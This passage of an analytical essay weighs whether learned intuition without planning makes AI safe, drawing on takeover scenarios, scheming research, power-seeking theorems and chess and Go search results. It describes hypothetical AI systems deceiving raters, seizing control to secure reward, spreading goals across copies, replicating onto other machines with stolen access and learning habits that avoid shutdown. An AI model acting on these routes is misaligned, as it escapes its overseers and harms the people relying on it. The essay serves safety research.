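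In the second story, from Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, an AI is trained with human feedback on many different tasks. The people rating its work make predictable mistakes, so it sometimes earns more reward by deceiving them. It learns to want reward, and after deployment it takes over to secure more. This requires the AI to want reward even where nobody is giving any out. Reward is a number in a training program, so the AI would have to extend the idea to something in the outside world, such as the digits stored in a certain data centre, and plan to increase that. An AI has no such motive if it cares only about reward in the current episode, or if it flatters raters when it has them and otherwise falls back on habit. Violet Hour compares this to people who lose their religious faith, who don't usually devote themselves to what God would have wanted if he existed.

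Yudkowsky would probably reply that a reliably helpful assistant must contain something that selects helpful outputs, and that an effective selector amounts to a fixed preference about outcomes. Violet Hour agrees that a selector is needed, but thinks it could follow a rule such as "do what the user asks, within certain standards", which doesn't specify a state of the world to bring about. In an exchange with a commenter, Violet Hour imagines a child asking an AI for help with code. The request activates one influence towards solving coding problems and another towards being considerate. Together they produce some possible replies, and the AI picks the one that both support. The AI is searching explicitly, on a small scale, but only to answer the child's question.

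Violet Hour's argument is about who has to supply the evidence, and it doesn't prove that lasting goals won't form. It works best against people who infer lasting goals from competence alone. A company could still deliberately train an AI to pursue one aim for years.

### Unpredictable failures and rare plans

A system that depends on its training data can fail in ways that nobody would predict from reading it. In *emergent misalignment*, developers train a model to write insecure code and it starts expressing a wish to harm people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by treating the assistant as a character that the model learned to write in pretraining. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training makes the whole character more malicious. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the effect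 goes away. The dataset does seem to be a means of alignment, but what a model learns from it depends on more than the behaviour it contains, and unsafe answers can come from data with no explicit examples of them.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI failures look like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They had several models repeat science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each, and split the errors into two parts:

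$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's errors into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They call the share due to variance *error-incoherence*. It rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

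This favours the intuition view, since the models' mistakes grew less consistent when they had the most opportunity to deliberate. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes steadier. If a model's error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The measure also wouldn't detect an AI that answered test questions well while waiting for a chance to do something else.

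A deeper difficulty is that how often an agent plans is weak evidence of how much its plans matter. Someone who does a company's accounts out of habit can still plan an embezzlement. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) compare three kinds of motivation that could earn high reward in training. An AI might seek reward or something close to it, scheme for a long-term goal, or have what they call a kludge, a patchwork of drives that each work in certain contexts. Shard theory predicts something like the kludge, which has an advantage in speed because specific habits are quicker than working out what to do. But a schemer could also use quick habits for routine work.

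Mallen and Shlegeris think varied training could wear down the patchwork. An AI in an unfamiliar training environment has no suitable habit, but it may be able to work out what would score well. If it acts on that and gets rewarded, training strengthens the general motive behind the choice. A patchwork is more likely to last if developers keep using the same few kinds of reward. This pressure is probably the best available argument for the Preference Assumption, but *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives it little weight.

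A goal that comes from a prompt may also outlast the task. One commenter on Violet Hour's essay imagines a typo in a prompt that turns one copy of an AI into a paperclip maximizer. The copy hacks other computers and gives new copies the same prompt, so the goal persists without being in the weights. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes a less exotic scenario, in which an AI that cares only about its current score is given an ambitious assignment. One copy adopts a long-term goal while working on it, and the goal spreads to other copies through shared memory. This might need to happen only once. Even so, Redwood Research considers such AIs notably safer than ones that start with a shared long-term goal, partly because people can often satisfy them with few resources.

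Violet Hour answers that having a goal gives an agent some reason to preserve it, but not necessarily enough. Most people who want money wouldn't rob a badly guarded bank, because they care about other things too. This answer is plausible for an AI whose standards of conduct govern all its goals, but much less plausible for the copy with the typo.

### What has changed since 2022

Written reasoning has weakened the premise that a trained network can't loop. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how language models have improved greatly since late 2024 by using more computation while generating an answer. Under the original argument, extra computing power would go into fitting the data more closely. Some of it now goes into working on the problem at hand, as it does in a planner.

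Reinforcement learning has done more damage to the idea that behaviour stays near the training data. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they typically maximise something like

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. According to *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, developers of reasoning models often dropped this penalty to help the models learn. Restraints are coming back as models use tools more, but they limit drift from the version that produced the latest attempts, so many small steps can still take a model far from where it began.

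Mallen and Shlegeris note that pretraining still shapes how models behave after reinforcement learning, and that many models probably never discover forms of cheating that training would have rewarded. The idea that training text limits a model's ability has held up less well, since AI systems have proved conjectures whose proofs were not in any training text. That limit may hold better where answers can't be checked automatically, as with the alignment textbook from 2100.

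Intuition still takes little compute, and written reasoning depends on it, because learned intuition determines which ideas the model considers at all. But the safety argument holds only if that intuition was learned from safe examples. Reinforcement learning can turn any strategy that earned reward into a quick habit, including one that no person demonstrated.

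## The case that competence is dangerous however it is computed

Some people argue that it makes little difference whether an AI system finds an action by searching or already has it as a habit. If the system reliably produces actions that work, they argue, some of those actions will involve gaining power, because power is useful for almost anything. Byrnes and his opponents, by contrast, mostly agree that the kind of machine matters a great deal, though they disagree about what kind advanced AI will be.

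### The paperclip script

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues for this with a story about a language model that ought to be harmless. The model has superb intuition but no wants and no memory, and each forward pass is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

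The model has no hidden motive for writing this program. Training shaped it to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is arguably a better answer than a shop. The model doesn't even have the correct command for calling itself, so it makes up a plausible one.

The owner reads the program and decides not to run it, but the essay then describes what might have happened otherwise. One call to the model returns a note that the programs are badly coordinated, with a suggestion to tell each of them how much time is left. Doing this requires another call to rewrite the parent program, and later calls improve it further. The programs spread to other machines, using access commands left in the owner's command history. Eventually one branch starts storing its results in a database, works far better than the others and shuts them down. The optimization happens in the programs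 around the model, which is no smarter than at the start.

For this to happen, the model's suggestion has to be good enough to work, someone has to run it, and the program has to make enough further calls for the results to build on each other. The essay acknowledges that the code might crash, or place a lot of orders and stop. The chance that the process keeps going depends steeply on the quality of the model's answers. Suppose each working program requests 10 more, and each of those works independently with probability $q$. If $q$ is 5%, a working program produces an average of 0.5 working successors, and the process is certain to die out. If $q$ is 20%, the average is two, and the process has about an 84% chance of never dying out. Better intuition could therefore turn a process that dies out into one that keeps growing, without any change in how the model computes.

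The need for someone to run the code offers less protection than it once did. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective, a language model develops a plan, and software carries out the plan automatically and adjusts it in response to feedback. The people who set up such an agent have already agreed to run what it writes, though they can limit what it can access.

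The weakest part of the story is its assumption that the best answer is the one that gets the most paperclips. Developers train models on what people consider a good answer, and few people would be happy with a program that takes over their computers. A model with excellent intuition about what its owner wants would recommend the shop. The essay replies that dangerous options keep appearing whenever the owner pushes for better results. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model, and if the owner asks only for advice on running a factory, it helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone. This is a fair warning about owners who care only about results, but it doesn't show that a model would ignore an owner's other concerns.

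The story also contains more search and planning than its moral suggests. The swarm of programs is a search that runs outside the model, and the essay accepts that the model wrote the first program with some idea of what running it would achieve. Still, the story shows that a model can become the most capable part of a system that pursues a lasting goal without having such a goal in its own weights.

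### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study how many goals would make power useful, which we can't learn from a story. They prove theorems about Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The theorems don't depend on how anyone computes the policy, so they apply to a memorised table of actions as much as to a planner.

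Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button takes it to state A, where it stays forever. The right button lets it choose between states B, C and D, and it then stays in whichever it picks. The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the final state matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one. The right button is therefore optimal with probability

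$$P\big(\max(R_B,R_C,R_D)>R_A\big)=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

If A stands for being switched off, this means that three quarters of such goals give the agent a reason to avoid it.

The theorems don't require independent draws. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and the 10 goes to A in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the right button is better. Turner and colleagues call the full set of such reassignments an *orbit*. When they say that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit

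$$\#\{R' : \text{right beats left}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R' : \text{left beats right}\}$$

where $R'$ runs over the reassignments. An even split satisfies this, so "most" can mean as little as half, leaving ties aside. They prove their results for probability distributions over reward functions too, which covers an observer who doesn't know what the agent's reward is.

They define the power of a state $s$ as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

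$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and at higher values the agent gives more weight to later rewards. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, and the state where the agent chooses between B, C and D has a power of 3/4.

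The conditions for these results are strict. One theorem holds at every discount rate and compares two actions by the patterns of visits to states that each makes available, with later visits discounted. Action $a$ is optimal at least as often as action $a'$, in the sense of "most" above, if two conditions hold:

- Swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern available after $a'$ into a pattern available after $a$.
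- The agent can reach the states that follow $a$ or $a'$ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, in its present state.

This theorem doesn't apply to the two buttons, because it requires the patterns to match step by step and the right button involves an extra step before the agent settles.

Another theorem, which does cover the buttons, applies to agents that maximise average reward. It compares two sets of patterns, where each pattern records how often the agent visits each state in the long run. The larger set is optimal at least as often as the smaller one if it contains a copy of the smaller set, again after swapping pairs of states, and if neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best. So these agents tend not to settle in any particular state if they could settle in others. Many models represent shutdown as a single state that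 the agent can't leave, and in those models most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to avoid a nearby ghost, though hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

The action that leads to more power isn't always the one more likely to be optimal, however. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power measures the average reward the agent could get, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many reward functions favour it. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

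### Decision rules that do not plan

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so theorems about optimal policies have limited application to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any decision rule with an adjustable parameter $\theta$, which could be a reward function, a utility function or a number. Let $p(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the rule brings about an outcome in the set $X$. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if changing $\theta$ can turn a preference for $A$, meaning $p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta)$, into a preference for $B$.

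More precisely, a rule is $n$-retargetable if, within each orbit of parameter settings, there are $n$ rearrangements $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ such that whenever $\theta$ favours $A$,

$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\;p(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)\quad\text{for every } i$$

Every rearranged setting must also be a permitted parameter value, and two different rearrangements must never produce the same setting, even when they start from different settings that favour $A$. If these conditions hold, at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$, because each setting that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two settings that favour $A$ share a partner. In the button example, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D gives three rearrangements, which is why the split was 18 to 6.

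A decision rule can tend to keep Pac-Man alive without any planning. One of Turner and Tadepalli's rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. The rule involves no goal or prediction, but he survives under five of its six settings. The same tendency appears in a rule that picks a final state at random, because Pac-Man is alive in most of those states, but not in a rule that always chooses death.

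These examples show that the theorem is general but its definition of power-seeking is weak. The random rule survives most of the time, but it wouldn't go around an obstacle to do so. People who worry about AI resisting correction have in mind a system that keeps trying when someone blocks its first attempt. The theorem is only about how many parameter settings lead a rule to end up in the larger set of outcomes, so it doesn't show that the rule would persist.

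It also matters what the parameter controls. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that every action except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If a rule's parameter controls only which action it selects, the player will die under most settings. The player tends to survive only if the parameter controls which *outcome* the rule brings about. Consequences therefore still matter under the theorem, because something has to connect the parameter to outcomes, though this can happen during training instead of when the agent acts.

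Turner and Tadepalli suggest that this connection will hold more reliably as training methods improve. Their example is DQN, an older reinforcement learning method that explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Since no reward will make it leave, it isn't retargetable towards the rest of the game. A method that can explore three more rooms could learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword outside it, depending on which gives more reward. If it stays for the key, swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods are often impressive because developers can point them at many different outcomes. They also speculate that sufficiently capable methods will produce agents that seek power in the real world, in which case the risk would come from the same flexibility that makes the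 methods useful.

There is some evidence that competence and influence go together in language-model agents. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much an agent's actions affect the states it later reaches, using

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\big]$$

where $I$ is the information that the action $a_t$ gives about a randomly chosen future state $s_*$, over and above what the present state $s_t$ already gives. The method needs only a record of observations and actions, not the agent's goals or internal workings. The measure correlated strongly with average task performance in text games, web browsing and tool use. But it records how much influence agents have while doing tasks, and an agent can have a lot of influence without trying to get more.

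### Does training pick goals at random?

The main objection to the theorems is that training doesn't sample goals evenly from an orbit. A developer who rewards an assistant for answering questions isn't equally likely to end up with every rearrangement of that reward. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking, which is plausible, though the theorems don't prove it.

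Turner has since strongly criticized this use of the theorems. One reason is that an agent trained on a reward need not adopt it as a goal, so counting reward functions doesn't count the goals that trained agents might have. Turner now thinks that it was a mistake to focus on optimal policies at all, and that the theorems are more informative about systems that already choose between outcomes according to something they care about. This view reopens much of the disagreement about planning that the theorems seemed to avoid.

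Counting can also be a very poor guide to what training produces. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers between 0 and 9,999. If a network learns addition from 992 of these pairs, almost every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers for nearly all the other pairs. From a count of functions, we would expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do learn to add. Training strongly favours some functions over others, and the same could be true of goals. A better count would give each function a weight equal to the share of possible network parameter settings that implement it, but nobody knows how to do this for goals in a large network. The simple count's failure removes a reason to expect power-seeking, but it doesn't show that training favours harmless goals.

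Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related criticism with a moral example. Suppose you can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If you shuffle the values you assign to these four outcomes, a crime ranks highest in three quarters of the arrangements, as the right button did. But nobody would conclude that you were lucky not to be a criminal, or that inventing further crimes would make you more likely to commit one. The theorems don't model what matters, which is how you came to have your values.

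Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the environment. If the left button led not to shutdown but to "Dreamland", a network of nine states that the agent could move between but never leave, and in which it did harmless things like counting sheep, the same calculation would make pressing that button optimal with probability 9/12, or 3/4. It is far more likely that the agent would regard these states as much the same than that developers could make AI safe by offering it enough kinds of sheep-counting. But if an agent's values can make nine states count as one, they can also make B, C and D count as one, and then the right button loses its advantage.

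I think this is the most damaging criticism of the simple count, because real outcomes have many such similarities. It is less damaging to the informal argument that power is useful. Money helps people because many of the things they actually want cost money, not just because there are many ways to spend it.

Even an agent that finds power useful may not pursue it to catastrophic lengths. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the stronger claim that many agents would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Resisting shutdown doesn't establish the stronger claim either. An agent that wants to save whales has a reason to stay switched on, but that isn't a reason to take over the world. Thorstad expects advanced systems to learn enough about morality to avoid gross errors, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to speed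 up cancer research. The refusal is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right values without acting on them.

Other philosophers question instrumental convergence itself. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its present goals. If so, goal preservation is no longer an example of convergence, but an agent could still gather resources for whatever goal it had at the time. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the conclusions about danger.

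Tarsney defends part of the thesis using finite decision trees, without assuming which outcomes the agent values. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal in a real sense, but that it often fails to predict what an agent will do, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a shipping fleet and a satellite network each make possible things that the other doesn't. The prediction is stronger for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, because such power includes nearly everything the alternatives offer. The thesis is therefore most informative about the most dangerous agents. But Tarsney assumes throughout that the agent maximises expected utility, so the result is about agents that choose by outcomes and can't be applied directly to a collection of habits.

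In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found that power-seeking answers from one small reasoning model rose from 25% to 46% of test items early in reward training and then fell to 12%. Experience so far therefore does not suggest that more reward training always increases power-seeking.

### Training as a search over policies

The most persuasive reason to doubt that intuition is safe is that training is itself a search over policies, so the finished network can carry the results of optimization that it never performs. This argument does not depend on counting goals. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* places the search in training instead of inside the model.

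Training can find strategies that no single run would reveal. Suppose an agent's computer is switched off in 1% of training episodes, which ruins its task. A policy that first copies its work to a second machine succeeds every time, while an otherwise identical policy succeeds 99% of the time. The copying usually achieves nothing in a given episode, but it produces 10,000 extra successes over a million episodes, so training can gradually strengthen the habit. The finished agent then makes copies without ever predicting a shutdown or comparing alternatives. Copying work is harmless, but the same process could teach an agent to keep passwords it no longer needs or to avoid steps where a person might interrupt it. Someone who examined the agent for signs of planning would find none, because training had already found the strategy before the agent was deployed.

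This search is limited because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent has tried. For example, rewards outside the first room of Montezuma's Revenge had no effect on an agent that never left that room. Unlike explicit search, a learned policy needs either practice at a task or generalisation from something similar. Developers presumably don't let their models practise taking over the world, so no model will have learned a habit of doing it.

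But a takeover might consist mostly of ordinary steps, such as getting access to an account, copying files, persuading someone or working round an obstacle. Developers reward many of these during training because they are useful. A system with good enough intuition might combine them in a new situation, as the model in the paperclip story combined a familiar kind of program with a familiar request. The safety of learned intuition therefore depends on how far it generalises, and on whether it could carry out a long and unfamiliar combination of steps without planning.

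## How much playing strength remains when search is removed

Games give the cleanest measure of how much a system depends on search, because researchers can have the same network play with and without it. The best-known result comes from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. With search, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. The bare network, which played whatever move it rated most likely, had a rating of 3,055. That was slightly below the original AlphaGo, which, as *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) recounts, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Learned intuition alone was therefore enough to play Go at about the level of a professional, and adding search took the program far beyond any human.

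### What a gap in Elo means

These ratings use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 200 points below an opponent should score about 24%. For AlphaGo Zero the gap is 2,130 points, so the bare network should score

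$$\frac{1}{1+10^{2130/400}}\approx 4.7\times10^{-6}$$

against the full program, or about one win in 210,000 games.

That prediction is much less reliable than it looks. Checking it directly would take hundreds of thousands of games, nearly all of them won by the full program. Large rating gaps are instead estimated from chains of matches between closer opponents, so errors accumulate. The rating system also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that this assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. If the full program had a blind spot that cost it one game in 10,000, the bare network would score 20 times better than predicted. A gap of 2,000 points is safer to read as a sign of overwhelming superiority than as a forecast of how often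 the weaker player will win.

Later Go programs show the same pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates the network of KataGo, a leading open-source program, at about 2,738 without search, which is the level of a weak professional on a scale that also covers human players. Eight steps of search per move add about 325 points. Using 512 steps adds about 1,762, for a rating of 4,500, which is more than 600 points above the best human, though this estimate also assumes transitivity.

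Gaps in chess tend to look smaller, partly because strong players often draw, and Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the Elo scale. Even so, Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found a gap of about 1,600 points in a small chess network trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs. Each rating below comes from 100 games against a version of Stockfish of similar strength.

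| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches provide half of the total gain, and the last 90,000 provide less than a tenth of it. A little search corrects many poor initial judgments, but each further improvement takes far more searches.

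### Chess with almost no search

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind made the most famous attempt to play chess without search. They trained their largest network, which has 270 million parameters, on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. In blitz, a fast form of chess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People and programs on Lichess mostly play within their own groups, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. People also tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to waste its advantage.

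The network wasted winning positions. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The network also had no memory of its previous moves, so it could start one winning line, switch to another on the next move and never finish the game. To prevent this, the team added a check with Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. If Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish preferred. So even the rating of 2,895 includes some help from search, in positions where the network needed to stick to a plan.

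Whether this is "grandmaster level", as DeepMind's team described it, depends on what the phrase means. A human grandmaster needs an official rating of 2,500, earned mostly in slow games, and online ratings run well above official ones. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because nobody has tested any of these networks in slow games. Outside online blitz, they found only one record of play against a person, a five-game exhibition in which a Leela network beat a player rated about 2,100. DeepMind's network beat a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and, by the team's count, lost only 2 of 365 games against people. That is strong evidence about blitz, but blitz favours the network, because humans play much better with two hours to think than with three minutes, while the network plays the same either way.

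DeepMind's network also wasn't the strongest of its kind. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), by the developers of Leela Chess Zero, compares the two groups' networks on difficult chess puzzles. Leela's newest network solved more of them with its first choice of move than DeepMind's did by comparing every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues accept that Leela's networks are stronger, and note that they aimed to study how well a general-purpose network can absorb a search algorithm rather than to build the best engine.

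Puzzle accuracy, however, can be a misleading measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of a Leela network only on puzzles, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its chess rating fell by about 258 points. Games are a better test. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which DeepMind's network was given a fixed rating of 2,299. A Leela network with 191 million parameters reached 2,374 by playing its first choice, using less than a fiftieth of the computation per move that DeepMind's network used. When it instead compared the positions after every legal move, it reached 2,466, the highest rating on that scale.

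Networks without search still play much worse than engines with full search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish had a rating of 2,935 with 1.5 seconds per move. DeepMind's network has an expected score of about 2.5% against it, and the best Leela network about 6%, if ratings from the two tournaments are comparable. Engines in serious competition get far more time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for the full Leela program, on a different scale from either tournament.

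Without search, a Leela network finds forced mates less reliably as they get longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested one on positions with a forced mate and counted a success only if it found a winning move every time. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates offer more chances to slip, but that explains only part of the decline. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If those positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five only about 75% of the time ($0.580/0.772$), compared with 94% for a mate in three. Its intuition gets worse as the consequences of a move get further away, which is where search helps most.

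### Search as the teacher

Search produced most of what these networks learned, so their strength does not come from intuition alone. DeepMind's network learned from Stockfish's searches, and the Leela networks learned from games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions before each move. Monroe and colleagues found that the type of network that guided those searches hardly mattered, and concluded that the strength of the teacher mattered far more.

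Networks without such a teacher are weaker. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network of 210 million parameters on more than a billion games to predict the moves of people rated at least 1,800. It reached a rating of 1,837 against a weakened Stockfish, and further training on games between stronger players raised this to 1,890. The rating scale differs from the one used for Leela, so the exact gap means little, but the network was similar in size, had plenty of data, and mainly lacked better moves to copy.

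Copying a searcher has its own ceiling. Ruoss and colleagues expected their method to be unlikely to produce a player much stronger than its teacher, and their network ended up about 400 points below the Stockfish that taught it, which had only 50 milliseconds for each move it evaluated. AlphaZero and its relatives avoid this ceiling by making the teacher improve along with the student. Braun's description of the loop explains how. At each step, the search follows the move $a$ that maximises

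$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is how well the move has done in the search so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy network gave the move before any search. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited the position, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those visits in which it tried this move. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores, and Braun sets it to 1.5.

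Suppose the network likes capturing a pawn and gives it a probability of 0.6, while a quiet defensive move gets 0.2. After 100 visits, the search has tried the capture 60 times with an average value of 0.10, and the quiet move 10 times with an average of 0.15. The capture's score is

$$0.10+1.5\times0.6\times\tfrac{10}{61}\approx0.25$$

and the quiet move's is

$$0.15+1.5\times0.2\times\tfrac{10}{11}\approx0.42$$

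The search therefore visits the quiet move next. If the move keeps doing well, it will get most of the visits, and training will then raise the probability the network gives it before any search, so the next search will have a better starting point.

The two parts also improve each other in the finished program. The full Leela engine gained more than 100 points when Monroe and colleagues added their new network, over twice what Stockfish had recently gained from 14 months of work. Versions of Leela with these networks later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

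In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind examined where planning helps most. They varied the search in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, across tasks that included video games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. Planning helped most during training, where it gave the network better targets and more useful experience. Shallow, simple searches did as well as elaborate ones except in tasks that needed the hardest reasoning. Planning alone wasn't enough to make the agents generalise well.

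Networks can also learn to play well without search during training. In Go, one trained this way by self-play reached about AlphaGo's level after five months on seven GPUs. Miłosz and colleagues also used self-play without search to improve a Leela network that had already learned from search. They had good reason to expect a gain, because the network had trained on games by a stronger player, which reached different positions from its own games. But it gained only about 17 points at best. It mostly learned to choose winning moves that it had already ranked second or third, and it learned none to which it had given a probability below about 5%.

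### Paying in training or in play

If training can store the results of search, a developer can choose whether to use computing power in training or during play. Jones measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board, by training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and testing them with different amounts of search. On a 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. This reduction reaches its limit when the player looks at only one position per move, because there is no search left to remove.

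Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the system will play. Let $T$ be the compute for training, $p$ the compute for each move and $n$ the number of moves it will ever make. Training ten times as much is cheaper overall if

$$10T+\frac{np}{15}<T+np$$

which works out as $n>9.6\,T/p$. Suppose training costs as much as a million moves. The extra training then pays for itself after about 9.6 million moves. A company that answers billions of questions a month has a strong reason to buy intuition. Someone who needs one exceptionally good answer should pay for search.

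Jones was surprised that the rate was so even, because he had expected a little compute during play to replace much more training. His explanation is that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's answers for every position it might meet. For the same reason, replacing a lot of search takes a great deal of training. If chess had the same exchange rate as Hex, replacing the 100,000 searches per move in Braun's strongest player would take about 18,000 times more training, or roughly 120 years on the same eight GPUs. A network that small probably couldn't keep improving through so much training anyway. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) similarly infers from AlphaGo Zero's results that better training can't easily replace the advantage of search.

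Hex on a small board is also unusually favourable to learned intuition, because the rules are very simple and perfect play is within reach. The rate at which learned intuition can replace search could be quite different for writing software or running a business, and it might not be constant.

### Long games and hidden information

The strongest evidence that intuition can handle long strategies comes from video games. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2. It made around 20,000 decisions in each match of about 45 minutes, without searching through possible futures. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league in StarCraft II, placing above 99.8% of ranked players, also without search during play. Both networks could carry information from one moment to the next, which DeepMind's chess network could not.

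These results count against the idea that pursuing an objective over thousands of steps requires explicit search. But OpenAI Five had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years on the game it went on to play, a restricted version of Dota 2. Small errors also do less harm in Dota 2, where a slightly clumsy attack loses a team a little ground, than in chess, where one wrong move can throw away a forced mate.

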